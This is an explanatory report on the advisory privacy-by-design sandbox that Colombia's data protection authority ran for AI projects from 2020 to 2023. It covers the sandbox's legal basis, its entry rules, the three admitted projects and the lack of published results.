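# Colombia's data protection sandbox for artificial intelligence projects, 2020 to 2023

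## Why the SIC set up the sandbox and what powers it used

In 2021 and 2022 Colombia's data protection authority, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), ran a small advisory scheme, which it called a "sandbox", for artificial intelligence projects that would use personal data. Companies and public bodies could apply while still designing a product, and the SIC would advise them on data protection law before they collected anyone's data. The SIC published draft rules in November 2020 and the final text in April 2021, then admitted two projects in 2021 and one in 2022. Camacho Gutiérrez (2025), in *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa*, a review for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, found no record of admissions in 2023 and no published results.

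### The authority, the statute and the terms

Under Decree 4886 of 2011, which sets out its structure, the SIC is responsible for data protection as well as consumer protection, competition and industrial property. Its data protection branch, headed by a deputy superintendent, enforces Law 1581 of 2012, Colombia's general data protection statute. The law covers the collection, storage, use, circulation and deletion of any information that can be linked to an identifiable person. It mainly applies to controllers, the people or organisations that decide on a database or on how personal data are used. A controller normally needs the prior, express and informed consent of the people concerned. Law 1581 is a "statutory law", a class that the constitution reserves for fundamental rights and a few other matters. Only Congress can amend it, by a stricter procedure than for ordinary statutes.

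A 2013 decree, now part of Decree 1074 of 2015, adds a rule of demonstrated accountability (*responsabilidad demostrada*). Under this rule, a controller must be able to prove, when the SIC asks, that it has taken appropriate and effective measures to meet its duties. The SIC quoted the rule in an August 2024 circular on AI.

Privacy by design means building privacy measures into a project before it receives any personal data, and keeping them throughout its life. A company planning a shopping assistant might decide at the outset that the assistant can work from past purchases and does not need the customer's location. Privacy by default means that a product's initial settings limit it to the data its purpose needs. If location is an optional feature, it stays off until the customer turns it on. A privacy impact assessment is a written study, made before the project starts, of how the project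 will use personal data, what risks follow and how the developer will reduce them.

The word "sandbox" comes from computing, where programmers run untrusted software in an isolated space so that it cannot damage the rest of the system. Financial regulators borrowed it for temporary, supervised schemes in which they work with selected innovators. In the academic literature that Camacho Gutiérrez reviews, the company gets some relief from the law and the regulator gets to observe the technology closely. A scheme that suspends or relaxes rules is called a derogation sandbox. The SIC's was an advisory sandbox, which offers only guidance and leaves every legal duty in force.

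### The gap in Law 1581

In *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in Artificial Intelligence projects* (2021), the final rules in English, the SIC began its argument by observing that Law 1581 does not contain privacy by design or by default. It then cited its own power to recommend changes to the law as technology develops. It linked these two points more plainly when it entered the sandbox for a prize run by the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide forum of data protection authorities. The *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2021 Entry Form* (2021) describes the sandbox as a tool "to verify in practice" the importance of writing the principle into Colombian regulation.

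This is a loose research question because its wording assumes that the principle is important and leaves the sandbox to confirm it. The rules' objectives include recommending legal changes "if necessary", but the rules name no indicator, comparison or threshold for the SIC to decide whether the law needed changing.

People who commented on the draft were not sure what the gap was either. In an earlier study of Colombian AI consultations for the digital rights group Fundación Karisma, Camacho Gutiérrez (2022) reports that the SIC told them the gap was obvious because Law 1581 does not provide for privacy by design. She accepts that this identifies a problem but objects that it does not explain why a sandbox was the right response.

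Her objection has merit, because the gap was narrower than the SIC suggested in its answer. The SIC already treated privacy by design as one way of meeting the accountability rule, and had recommended it in guidance since 2019. A controller that built in safeguards early could therefore count them towards its existing duties. Colombian law did not expressly require controllers to do this, and only Congress could add that requirement to Law 1581.

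### Where the idea came from

The SIC says its work on personal data and AI began on 18 March 2019. That year it issued three guides, on personal data in e-commerce, personal data in marketing and advertising, and accountability in international data transfers. All three recommended privacy, ethics and security by design and by default, as well as privacy impact assessments. In June 2019 the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, an association of data protection authorities, approved general recommendations on personal data in AI. The SIC had helped draft these recommendations, which repeated the same advice.

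The sandbox rules clearly draw on these guides. They limit entry to projects in e-commerce, advertising or marketing, the fields covered by two of the three guides. In the Spanish original, the SIC's *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto* (2021), the chapter on impact assessments refers to "the e-commerce project" where the English version has "the AI project", most likely because the SIC copied the passage from the earlier e-commerce guide.

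A government mandate followed in November 2019 with CONPES 3975, the national policy on digital transformation and AI. CONPES is the national council for economic and social policy, and its numbered documents set tasks for public bodies. According to Camacho Gutiérrez's 2022 study, CONPES 3975 called for an ethical framework for AI, regulatory sandboxes, an international advisory council and a data infrastructure, among other things. The SIC presented its sandbox as consistent with that policy. The Presidential Council for Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, an office of the presidency, gave technical guidance, while the SIC kept sole authority over the sandbox and its conditions.

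The same presidential office had published a conceptual model for AI sandboxes in 2020, which Armando Guío wrote under an agreement with CAF, the Latin American development bank. Guío defined a sandbox as a safe space for testing products without all the normal regulatory consequences, which is a derogation sandbox. The SIC quoted his argument that a single authority or discipline has too limited a view of a technology like AI to justify inviting other public and private bodies to take part or observe, but it left out the relief from regulatory consequences.

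### The legal powers, article by article

The SIC relied on general powers, which it quoted in the rules, to open the data protection sandbox. No statute or decree required it to open one. The right-hand column below shows what each power can reasonably support.

| Provision | What it empowers the SIC to do | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Law 1581, art. 21(i) | Suggest or recommend changes to the rules in line with developments in technology, computing and communications | Using lessons from projects to propose reform |
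| Decree 4886, art. 1(1) | Advise the national government and help to form policy, including on data protection | Reporting those lessons to government |
| Decree 4886, art. 1(61) | Give instructions, set criteria that make compliance easier, and lay down procedures for applying the rules | Guidance to organisations that use personal data |
| Decree 4886, art. 1(65) | Carry out publicity, promotion and training | Workshops and outreach |
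| Decree 4886, art. 3(1) and (5) | Exercise the advisory and instructing powers through the superintendent's office | A decision by the superintendent to open the scheme |
| Decree 4886, art. 16(1) and (2) | Through the deputy superintendent for data protection, advise on policy, ensure compliance and propose new provisions | Running the scheme in the data protection branch |

Camacho Gutiérrez objects that the SIC relied on its own interpretation of these powers to launch the sandbox. She says no statute or lower-ranking legal instrument accompanied the launch to explain why an authority that had worked for ten years without sandboxes now wanted one. She makes a similar point about France, where the data protection authority also treated its sandbox as part of its ordinary task of guiding organisations.

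She is right that the SIC was interpreting the articles, because their text doesn't mention a sandbox, the selection of participants or months of individual advice to one company. The advice in article 1(1) is for the government. Article 1(61) comes closest, since helping a developer comply is a natural way to find out which criteria make compliance easier, but "criteria" and "procedures" suggest guidance for everyone. The SIC's legal basis is therefore strongest where it turns work on a single project into guidance that others can use, which it listed among the expected benefits of the scheme. On this reading, publication both informs the public and connects individual advice to the power that the SIC cited for giving it.

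The rules do give reasons, including the gap in the law and the national AI policy, so the complaint that reasons are missing is only partly fair. But the SIC issued the rules as a guidance document rather than a formal resolution, and Camacho Gutiérrez argues that sandboxes without an explicit legal basis are harder to challenge.

A broad reading of the SIC's powers is easier to defend than it would be if the sandbox had suspended the law or if the SIC's support had been binding. The SIC described that support as non-binding, and the Spanish text states that the scheme suspends none of "los deberes legales de la entidad" (the legal duties of the entity, meaning the SIC itself). Because its duty to supervise and enforce continued, the SIC concluded that participants had no exemption from data protection law during the project or afterwards.

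Article 16 poses a harder problem because it makes the deputy superintendent responsible for ensuring compliance, and the same office was to monitor the sandbox projects and send them recommendations. Camacho Gutiérrez asks whether an authority that has steered a company towards a particular course can later investigate it independently. The rules do not separate staff who advise from staff who investigate, so anyone copying the scheme would have to add that separation.

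The SIC has since used two of the powers without a sandbox. Baker McKenzie's handbook *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* describes the 2024 circular as an instruction that obliges organisations to identify and classify the risks of using AI on personal data and to carry out an impact assessment. *Personal Data Protection Framework in Relation to AI*, a note by the law firm OlarteMoure, reports that the SIC later published a study, under the national AI policy of 2025, of whether Colombian data protection law is sufficient for AI, with recommendations for updating it. That study falls within article 21(i).

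### Decree 1732 and the derogation sandbox

Eight months after the SIC's final rules, the government created a general framework for sandboxes that allow derogations from normal rules. The Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo's *Decreto 1732 de 2021* (2021), dated 16 December, implements a provision of Law 2069, the 2020 entrepreneurship law. The decree defines a regulatory sandbox as a mechanism for testing innovative products, services and business models without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences. Its recitals cite Guío's model as the basis of the concept. The SIC's sandbox also drew on that model, but only the decree kept the derogation.

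An authority that opens a sandbox under the decree may grant temporary waivers, suspensions, licences or permits. It must specify which rules it is relaxing, in what situations, for how long and where. Each participant receives a temporary operating certificate that lists the exceptions and their conditions.

Two provisions keep data protection out of the decree's sandbox framework. Article 2.2.1.19.2.2, paragraph 2, forbids any exception that affects people's fundamental rights and duties, or the procedures and remedies that protect them. Data protection is a fundamental right in Colombia, so no authority could use the decree to waive it. A company in an energy sandbox, for example, would still have to comply with Law 1581, and its certificate would have to set out the data protection requirements. Article 2.2.1.19.2.3, paragraph 6, excludes telecommunications, activities under the financial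 supervisor, and initiatives related to personal data protection from the framework for creating sandboxes, and leaves them to their own rules.

Camacho Gutiérrez thinks that, for data protection, those specific rules are the SIC's document of April 2021. If she is right, a binding decree defers to a text whose legal rank is unclear. She also asks how authorities are to tell when an AI sandbox falls to the SIC. The decree contains no test for this, and many AI products use personal data.

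The exclusion also had a drawback, because the decree's requirements did not apply to the SIC's scheme. Authorities under the decree must publish objective selection criteria and, before a sandbox closes, prepare an evaluation report with the participants. The authority then uses the report to draw up a plan for improving the rules. The SIC's own sandbox rules had left the choice of projects largely to its discretion, yet when it reviewed the draft decree as competition authority in November 2021, it pressed for objective selection criteria. The ministry accepted all its recommendations.

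### How the SIC made the rules

The SIC put the draft on its website on 4 November 2020. Citizens, public authorities, trade associations, companies and other organisations sent 17 submissions containing 77 comments, and the SIC answered them in a joint document on 2 February 2021. The final text followed in April. In the SIC's *Newsletter April* (2021), the data protection branch described the sandbox as a forum for advice and guidance, with non-binding support.

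The sandbox consultation was careful by Colombian standards. Camacho Gutiérrez's 2022 study covers seven AI policy documents from the executive branch and finds most of the consultations passive and inconsistent, often little more than an invitation to send written comments. The sandbox was the only one of the seven for which the authority published both an opening and a closing date. The SIC also held workshops with a survey, sorted the comments by theme and gave each theme's share of the total. It identified weaknesses in its draft and committed to improving it, while officials in other cases mostly thanked contributors, accepted or rejected their points and defended the draft. However, the SIC did not use the government's single consultation portal or publish a timetable for the steps after the deadline, and there was no later round of participation on how the sandbox worked in practice.

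Six of the 77 comments (about 7.8 per cent) asked for clearer objectives, and some suggested an introduction explaining what the sandbox was for. The final text opens with a background chapter and sets out six specific objectives.

The SIC's draft had six numbered sections in 25 pages, and the final text has nine in 33. The final version adds an account of the consultation to the background chapter and ends with a glossary and a list of acronyms. Its references include the Spanish data protection authority's guides to privacy by design and by default and the British authority's description of its own sandbox, none of which the draft linked to. These additions explain the scheme better, but it is much less clear whether the comments also changed its substance. Camacho Gutiérrez left tracing comments into final texts to future research, and several of the people she interviewed about Colombian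 AI consultations complained that they could not see what their contributions had changed.

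## The rules for entering and the work inside the sandbox

The SIC's April 2021 rules set six conditions for entry. A project had to use AI, focus on e-commerce, advertising or marketing, and involve personal data. It also had to be at the design stage and could not be complete or in operation, and the developer could not have begun processing personal data for it. Colombian companies, foreign companies and public bodies could submit proposals for free.

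### Which projects qualified

The limit to commercial projects was loose because the sandbox's glossary defines e-commerce and advertising broadly. Its definition of e-commerce, taken from a 1999 statute, covers the issues raised by any commercial relationship based on electronic messages, with or without a contract. It defines advertising as any communication intended to influence consumers' decisions. Most businesses that deal with customers online could fit a project under one of these definitions, so the SIC could choose from a wide range of projects in fields where it already had guidance. The limit still excluded some uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, that can do people more harm than a poorly targeted advertisement.

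The rules gave small firms no preference. Camacho Gutiérrez criticises this in AI sandboxes generally, because large technology companies start out far better equipped to innovate. She also argues that companies based abroad should have to accept local jurisdiction expressly, for example by appointing a representative in the country, since Latin American authorities struggle to enforce orders against them. The SIC didn't ask for this, which matters little while a project has no data but could matter a great deal after launch. An authority copying the scheme could easily make such acceptance a condition of entry.

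The condition on earlier processing had the largest effect. The Spanish original, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto en proyectos* (2021), excludes projects that have begun "ningún tipo de Tratamiento" (any kind of processing). Storage counts as processing under Colombian law, so a developer who had only stored a customer file for the project no longer qualified. Because this wording applies to the project rather than the applicant, a shop with years of order records could still apply if it had not used them to train or test the new system.

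Advice at this point can still change the design. Striking a data field from a plan takes almost no work, while removing it from a working product may mean rewriting software, retraining a model and asking customers for consent again. No customer bears the risk of a faulty prototype, and the SIC avoids advising a company whose system is already breaking the law. The condition also avoids a problem Camacho Gutiérrez cites from the literature on AI sandboxes, which is that test users often have not given informed consent to the experiment.

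The drawback is that nobody tests the projects on real users or real data. The rules cite a 2020 resolution in which the Global Privacy Assembly urged organisations to test an AI system's accuracy, robustness and security before use, and to look for bias in the system and its data. A developer can do part of this with artificial data, but such data will not show that the shop's real records contain few rural customers, or that people misunderstand the privacy settings. The SIC also hoped to evaluate "in real time" how well its strategies protected people's rights, which is difficult when it can examine only a plan.

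An authority that wanted both early advice and evidence could add a second stage after the design review, in which the developer runs a small trial with consenting users. The trial would need no exemption, because the developer would follow Law 1581 throughout.

### How the SIC could choose

Applicants had to complete a form on the sandbox website by a deadline. The SIC could ask for more information and, if necessary, hold sessions for everyone interested. It could select any number of proposals, or none, and it committed to publishing the results on the website, though it could change the publication dates.

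The SIC chose projects based on, "among others", their impact and relevance in the processing of personal data. The rules do not define impact, which could mean the number of people affected, the seriousness of the possible harm or the value of the lessons for other companies. In its entry for the Global Privacy Assembly awards, the SIC wrote of AI projects with "massive impact", which suggests that it meant scale. The rules do not include a scoring method or require the SIC to explain a refusal.

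This discretion helps an authority running its first sandbox, which cannot know how many proposals will arrive or how much work each will need, and should not have to spend a year on a weak one. But a rejected applicant could not tell which criterion it had failed, and outsiders could not check whether the SIC had favoured anyone. The decree on derogation sandboxes, which the Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo issued that December, requires authorities to state in advance how many participants they will admit and how they will assess them, for example by points or indicators.

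Camacho Gutiérrez also asks whether sandboxes treat companies inside and outside them equally. She cites a 2008 opinion by Miguel Poiares Maduro, then an advocate general at the EU's Court of Justice, who accepted that experimental laws treat people unequally but required them to be temporary and to set their scope by objective criteria. His opinion concerned European legislation and does not bind Colombia. The SIC's scheme was also less unequal, since participants and outsiders had the same legal duties. But participants received months of free specialist advice that their competitors did not, and published criteria would have made that easier to justify.

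### A year of advice

The SIC planned to start in July 2021 and to advise each project for at least a year. It could extend that period, and the rules set no maximum. Before work began, the SIC and the participant would meet to agree on the timetable and on each side's expectations and responsibilities. They would put the agreement in writing, as evidence of their commitments and so that others could later trace the SIC's advice.

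A separate agreement for each project lets the work fit the product, since a chatbot and a credit model raise different questions and need different timetables. According to Camacho Gutiérrez, however, these agreements also contain the terms on participants' liability and are not open to the public. Publishing a standard agreement, with commercial details in a confidential annex, would have kept most of the flexibility and shown outsiders who is liable for what.

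During the year, the deputy superintendent's office would monitor progress and send the participant reports with feedback, recommendations and observations. The rules offer specialised advice on the legal aspects of processing personal data, but no engineering help, computing facilities or datasets. The advice was not binding, so the participant could reject a recommendation and kept control of the design. This is a weakness, because a participant could spend a year in the sandbox and change very little, and the rules do not require it to record why it turned advice down.

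The rules limit the work to the design phase, but the programme lasts a year, which is a long time for an online business to keep a product in design. The rules do not specify whether a participant that finished early could launch while the SIC was still advising it. Allowing a launch would have given the SIC its first view of the system in use, so a new scheme should decide whether to allow this before it admits anyone.

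The SIC could also invite other public and private bodies to take part or observe, if their business or legal powers were relevant to the selected project. For instance, a financial supervisor might join a project on payments. The SIC expected these bodies to learn how to apply privacy by design in their own work. It also wanted other authorities to know its position, so that companies would not receive contradictory instructions. Observers create a commercial risk for the participant, because they might be competitors or supervisors with their own powers. The rules give the participant no veto over invitations and contain no provision on trade secrets, which leaves both to the written agreement.

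### The privacy impact assessment

Much of the advice concerned the privacy impact assessment. The rules suggest that a developer carry one out before designing the project, and they set three minimum parts:

1. A detailed description of what the project will do with personal data.
2. An assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people concerned.
3. The measures that will reduce those risks, including security, software design and other safeguards, with attention to third parties whom the project may affect.

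The results then become part of privacy by design. If the assessment shows that a data field creates a risk and does little for the product, the developer removes the field from the specification before anyone writes the software to collect it. In practice, nobody can describe the processing in detail until there is a design, so a developer would have to assess a first plan, revise it and assess it again.

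The Spanish text states that developers should classify risks as well as identify them, and links this to demonstrated accountability. Neither version supplies a scale or a level of risk at which a project should stop. Both list factors for deciding how strong security measures should be, such as the nature of the data, the possible harm and the size of the organisation. The Spanish list also includes the number of people and the amount of information involved. The English list omits this but adds the reliability of the algorithms and transfers across borders. A combined list would be better than either, because all of these factors matter for an AI project.

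After the sandbox ended, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio required a documented assessment with the same three parts wherever an AI product is likely to pose a high risk to people. This requirement is in its August 2024 circular, *Lineamientos sobre el Tratamiento de Datos personales en Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, which also requires a balancing test. Under that test, the processing must be able to achieve its aim, no milder measure may be equally effective, the purpose must be constitutional, and the benefits must outweigh the harm to data protection.

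### An invented example: a product recommender

This example and its figures are invented. An online shop for household goods has 50,000 registered customers and wants software that picks eight products for each customer's home page. Its first plan uses twelve data fields: name, email address, date of birth, gender, home address, phone location, device identifier, search terms, pages viewed, product bought, purchase date and price paid. The shop would record each phone's location every hour and keep all the data for five years.

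For the description, the team writes down what each field contributes. It wants location only to avoid recommending goods it cannot deliver. Hourly location readings over five years come to 43,800 per customer, or 2.19 billion for all customers, but the municipality on the delivery address would serve the purpose equally well. The location field would therefore also fail the necessity test in the 2024 circular.

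For the risk assessment, the team scores each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two numbers and decides to change anything that scores 10 or more. A leak of location histories is unlikely but very harmful, so it scores 2 × 5 = 10. Recommendations on a shared family computer could reveal a pregnancy or an illness to a relative, and this risk scores 4 × 4 = 16. If the recommender does not use purchases of baby and health products, the likelihood falls to 1 and the score to 4.

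The team then rewrites the specification:

| Feature | First plan | After the assessment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fields | Twelve | Four: random customer code, product bought, month of purchase, delivery municipality | The other details add risk and little to the recommendation |
| Baby and health products | Included | Excluded | Recommendations could expose private facts to others in the household |
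| Retention | Five years | 13 months | Covers one full year of seasonal buying and one month for comparison |
| Personalisation | On for everyone | Off until the customer turns it on | The shop can sell without it |
| Phone location | On | Not collected | The municipality is enough |

If each customer makes one purchase a month, the shorter retention period cuts the number of stored purchase records from 3 million to 650,000. The new default has a commercial cost because, if 30 per cent of customers turn personalisation on, the recommender serves 15,000 people and the other 35,000 see a general list of best-sellers. The original default would have been hard to defend anyway, since Law 1581 normally requires express consent.

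The shop could protect its best-seller list separately with differential privacy, a set of mathematical techniques for analysing data without revealing individuals' information. The 2024 circular names it as one way to put privacy by design into practice. Every month, the shop could count the buyers of each product and add or subtract a random number, typically about 2, before using the count. One customer changes a count by at most 1, so someone who sees a figure of 412 cannot confidently infer whether a particular person bought the product. Larger random numbers would protect customers better but make the ranking less accurate.

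The SIC could question any of these choices, and the shop would not have to agree. Neither could test inside the sandbox whether four fields and 13 months of purchases produce good recommendations, because running the software on the shop's order records would count as processing personal data, so the shop would have to check after launch. It would still owe its customers every duty under Law 1581, because it can link the random code back to a person.

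### What participants received

The SIC offered companies specialist support, lower legal risk and greater trust from customers and the market. It also said that if it investigated a participant or considered a sanction, it would examine whether the company met the standards of demonstrated accountability, citing article 27 of Decree 1377 of 2013. Under the article's last paragraph, when the SIC decides on a sanction, it takes into account whether it has verified that the data controller has specific measures and policies for handling personal data properly.

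Article 27 applies only when the SIC is weighing a sanction, so it does not prevent a complaint, an investigation or a finding that the company broke the law. It sets no fixed reduction in the sanction and does not affect claims for compensation. Every controller can invoke it, including those that never applied to the sandbox. The article also refers to personal data that a controller administers, and a sandbox project does not have any yet. The SIC's approval of a design would therefore carry limited weight unless the company could show that the finished product contained the same safeguards.

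The practical advantage of taking part was evidence of accountability. After a year, a participant would have an impact assessment, written feedback and a record of its decisions. The SIC could also use these records against a company that had ignored a warning, because the rules do not restrict how it may use sandbox records in an investigation. Applicants to a future scheme would want a written answer on how their records could be used before they disclosed a weakness.

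The SIC expected citizens to trust a product more because the data protection authority had been involved in it. But Camacho Gutiérrez cites a 2019 warning by M. Nikolova that consumers may mistake a regulator's supervision for an endorsement. That risk is greater in a scheme for advertising and marketing projects, and the rules do not limit how participants publicise their involvement.

Camacho Gutiérrez doubts that these benefits were enough to attract companies. She asks why an AI developer would choose the SIC's sandbox when one under Decree 1732 could suspend rules that hinder its project. The comparison is partly unfair to the SIC. The decree bans exceptions to fundamental rights, so no sandbox under it could exempt a developer from Law 1581 either.

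That reply explains why the SIC could not offer more, but it does not give companies a reason to join. Camacho Gutiérrez quotes Katerina Yordanova's 2022 argument that strong human rights guarantees make sandboxes less attractive, because their appeal comes mainly from lifting legal restrictions. Advice is most useful to a company that does not know how to comply, particularly a small one without a privacy lawyer. A large company benefits much less, because it can buy the same advice without showing its plans to the authority that may later fine it.

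## The projects admitted and what came of them

The SIC announced its first two projects on 17 August 2021, a few weeks after the planned July start, and the third on 25 January 2022. Camacho Gutiérrez, who quotes the SIC's selection notices, treats the announcements as separate 2021 and 2022 rounds, though they came only five months apart. The last column below assumes each project received one year of advice, the minimum.

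| Project | Developer | Selected | Purpose | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolución Index Core | NaaS Colombia S.A.S. | 17 August 2021 | An AI credit model for digital microcredit | August 2022 |
| Chatbot | Mayor's office of Barranquilla | 17 August 2021 | Answering residents and promoting the city's events and programmes | August 2022 |
| diyosoy | Wolman Group de Colombia Limitada | 25 January 2022 | Reducing online impersonation | January 2023 |

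### Evolución Index Core

Microcredit lenders make small loans, often to people with little credit history, so they have to estimate the risk of default from other information, which might include utility payments, purchases, phone use or answers on a form. The description that Camacho Gutiérrez quotes does not specify the data NaaS planned to use, and the privacy questions depend heavily on that choice.

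A phone's contact list contains details of people who never asked for a loan, and the lender has no practical way to get their consent. The applicant's consent also offers little protection if refusing means getting no loan. An impact assessment would have to address whether the model needs the list. The applicant's home district is a harder case. It may predict default fairly well, but partly because it is a proxy for income, and a model that relies on it can reject reliable borrowers because they live in a poor neighbourhood.

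NaaS could not settle such questions by experiment inside the sandbox. Developers normally train a credit model on past borrowers' details and whether each borrower repaid. The sandbox covered only the design phase, so the SIC could comment on the planned variables but could not see how often the finished model refused people who would have repaid.

Colombia also has a separate statute for credit histories, Law 1266 of 2008, which the SIC's rules don't include in their legal framework. The SIC had offered advice on the legal aspects of personal data in general, so its advice could still have covered that law. A lender that followed only Law 1581 would have missed some of its duties.

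### The Barranquilla chatbot

The mayor's office of Barranquilla, a large city on Colombia's Caribbean coast, wanted a chatbot that would answer residents more efficiently and advertise the office's own "products", such as events, programmes and calls for applications.

Combining these purposes creates the main privacy problem. Law 1581 lets a public body use personal data without consent when it needs the data for its legal functions. Answering a question about a property tax bill plausibly falls under that exception. Using the same conversation to decide which events to promote to that resident is much harder to justify without consent, so the design would have to keep the two uses separate.

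A chatbot also collects more data than its developer asks for. Someone enquiring about a subsidy may mention an illness, and Law 1581 gives health data extra protection. Deleting a field from the specification does not prevent this, because people can type anything. The developer has to decide how long to keep conversations, who may read them and whether software should remove sensitive details before storage. Under privacy by default, the chatbot would answer the question and keep no data for promotion unless the resident asked for news of events.

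This project probably suited the sandbox best of the three, because its hardest choices were about purpose and storage, which the SIC could judge from a written plan.

### diyosoy

Wolman Group planned an AI system to reduce the risk of impersonation online. The SIC, as quoted by Camacho Gutiérrez, said it would use a "genealogical neural network" based on techniques for drawing inferences from public personal data. A neural network is software that learns patterns from examples. "Genealogical" suggests that the system would use family ties, though how is not clear from the description. One plausible design would collect public records, infer from them that two people are siblings, and compare that with what a user claims about himself.

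Law 1581 does not require consent to use public data, but combining public records could still expose private facts. Two records might together reveal an adoption or an unacknowledged half-brother, though neither would alone. The system would also include relatives who had never used it. The SIC's rules advised developers to consider such third parties in an impact assessment, and that advice mattered most for diyosoy.

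The basic idea also has a security problem. If Wolman's software can work out a person's family ties from public records, a determined impostor can too. Those ties would then be poor proof of identity, and a leak of the inferred family tree would make impersonation easier.

Accuracy also matters, because a false alarm locks out a genuine user. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 people logging in are impostors, and the system catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine users. It would raise about 109 alarms, of which only nine would be correct. The SIC could not measure the error rate because the system did not yet exist, but it could have asked Wolman to give wrongly flagged users a second way to prove their identity.

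Public data are still personal data under Law 1581, so the ban on earlier processing would have prevented Wolman from storing even a small collection of public records to test its idea before applying.

### How well the projects fitted the entry rule

Evolución Index Core met the condition on e-commerce, advertising or marketing because the SIC's broad definition of e-commerce covered online loans, which are commercial relationships based on electronic messages.

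The chatbot fits the SIC's definitions of advertising and marketing less well. The definition of advertising refers to consumers, and the definition of marketing, taken from a 1964 textbook, describes companies directing goods and services to them. A mayor's office is not a company, and people applying for a city programme are not obviously consumers. The chatbot was mainly a public service tool, but the SIC's description gives a lot of space to its promotional use, perhaps to show that the project qualified.

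The quoted description of diyosoy does not mention commerce, advertising or marketing. An online shop might use it to check customers, but so might a bank, a university or a social network. Either the SIC read its rule very generously or it had changed the terms by January 2022. The title of the January notice refers to a "segundo corte de postulaciones" (second cut-off for applications), which suggests, but does not prove, that there was a single continuing call under the April 2021 rules.

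This flexibility brought in high-stakes projects, since a faulty credit model or identity check can keep someone from getting a loan or an account. But it put developers who took the rule literally at a disadvantage. A company with an AI tool for schools or clinics had good reason to think it was ineligible and may never have applied. If the SIC was willing to admit an identity checker, it should have dropped the sector limit or published its wider interpretation.

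### The missing results

Camacho Gutiérrez found no published results or lessons from either round. She had collected most of her data by December 2023 and published the review in August 2025. She wrote that the SIC appeared to have abandoned the scheme. She also questioned whether developers wanted it and whether the SIC could keep its policies going when the person in charge of data protection changed.

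The lack of new admissions is good evidence that the sandbox had stopped, but it does not explain why. She reports how many projects the SIC admitted but not how many applied, so it is unclear whether the SIC was turning most projects away or few were applying.

A change of priorities is also plausible. The SIC's *Informe de gestión y transferencia del conocimiento*, the handover summary of outgoing superintendent María del Socorro Pimienta, mainly covers 2023. Its lists of preventive and regulatory work on data protection contain a new study of security measures, an official guide, two circulars on advertising and a draft reform bill, but omit the sandbox. Pimienta also reports 93 sanctions and 1,975 administrative orders in data protection. The branch that handled this work also had to advise sandbox participants, so it may have been short of time.

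The OECD's online policy navigator has an entry on the SIC sandbox, but it contains no results. A web search for the three projects finds no later news. This is weak evidence that they failed, because a developer may rename a product, use it internally or sell it only to other businesses.

No public report on the outcome is known, but the SIC may have learned a good deal. If it followed its own rules, its files should contain the written agreements and the reports it sent to participants. A researcher could request these documents under Colombia's access to information law, Law 1712 of 2014, and ask the SIC to remove trade secrets. Even a partial release would show how many meetings took place and whether the participants changed their designs.

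Camacho Gutiérrez calls the silence bad practice in transparency, and makes the same criticism of the unpublished terms on participants' liability. In the SIC's partial defence, its rules required it to announce the selected projects, which it did, but not to publish a final report. Start-ups might also have stayed away if they expected the SIC to publish their plans.

That defence is weak, because the SIC had listed benefits that depended on sharing what it learned. It expected to create tools that companies outside the sandbox could use, and it wanted the projects to become models for later ventures, which would need to see the projects to follow them.

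The SIC could have published useful guidance without revealing business secrets. It could have explained when a lender may use information about an applicant's contacts, for the credit model; how a public body should separate services from promotion, for the chatbot; and how the law treats a private fact inferred from public records, for diyosoy. Two or three pages on each question would have helped other developers and given critics something to check.

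### Recognition before results

The sandbox nevertheless won some recognition abroad. The SIC entered it in the Innovation category of the Global Privacy Assembly's 2021 awards. Entries were due by 14 June 2021, before the sandbox was planned to start. Applicants could add links that would help explain an initiative "or its impact or success". The SIC supplied a segment of a television programme, the sandbox rules in two languages and its reply to the public comments, all of which concerned the plan because no project had begun.

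The SIC's *Newsletter July* (2021) announced award nominations for the sandbox and for a guide to demonstrated accountability, and listed October as the date for naming the winners. Voting closed on 13 August, four days before the SIC announced the sandbox's first two projects. The nomination therefore shows only that other authorities found the idea interesting, and winning would not have shown more than that.

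The same caution applies to the sandbox's reputation in Latin America. Camacho Gutiérrez notes that the concept documents for the Brazilian and Chilean sandboxes cite the Colombian case as a success. The Chilean document dates from 2021, before either of the first two projects could have completed its year of advice. Armando Guío wrote it, and he had also written the model that the SIC drew on. Brazil's consultation document followed in 2023, when no results had yet been published. Other authorities can fairly cite Colombia as a precedent for launching a sandbox, but they need other evidence that the design works.

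### Whether the sandbox changed any rule

One of the sandbox's stated aims was to recommend legal changes if they proved necessary. The SIC has since issued several instructions and worked on reform of Law 1581, and the three projects might have influenced some of this work.

The earliest is External Circular 06 of 15 July 2022, on personal data in advertising, marketing and commercial prospecting. Pimienta's entry for it in the SIC handover summary does not link it to the sandbox. Lessons from the chatbot could in principle have informed the circular, which covers the sandbox's field and came eleven months after the first admissions, but the SIC had been giving advice on the subject since its 2019 marketing guide. The summary also describes the SIC's contribution to the financial supervisor's planned circular on open finance, which was meant to promote competition and access to credit. Experience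 with a microcredit model would have been useful there, but Pimienta again mentions no link.

In External Circular 002 of August 2024, on personal data in AI systems, the SIC calls privacy by design, the sandbox's central idea, a proactive measure for meeting the accountability rule. The SIC's sandbox rules had already attributed this idea to guidance from 2019, so the wording predates the projects and is not evidence that they influenced the circular.

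The circular went further than the sandbox rules by making impact assessments compulsory for high-risk AI products. The SIC may have decided this after seeing how the participants handled voluntary assessments, but it could equally have drawn on its investigations or foreign law. A statement that one of the three developers had left out an important risk, for instance, would be much better evidence that the SIC learned from the sandbox than repeated wording is.

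The SIC justified the sandbox on the grounds that Law 1581 did not include privacy by design, so reform of that law would have been the most direct result. According to the SIC handover summary, the authority drafted a reform bill with the European Commission to bring Colombian law into line with regional and international standards. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required data protection by design and by default since 2018, so a bill modelled on European law would probably include privacy by design even without the sandbox.

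Camacho Gutiérrez reports that data protection bill 156 of 2023 was withdrawn from the lower house and that a different text was due to follow in the second half of 2024. She records no later stage and does not say whether the withdrawn bill was the one drafted with the European Commission.

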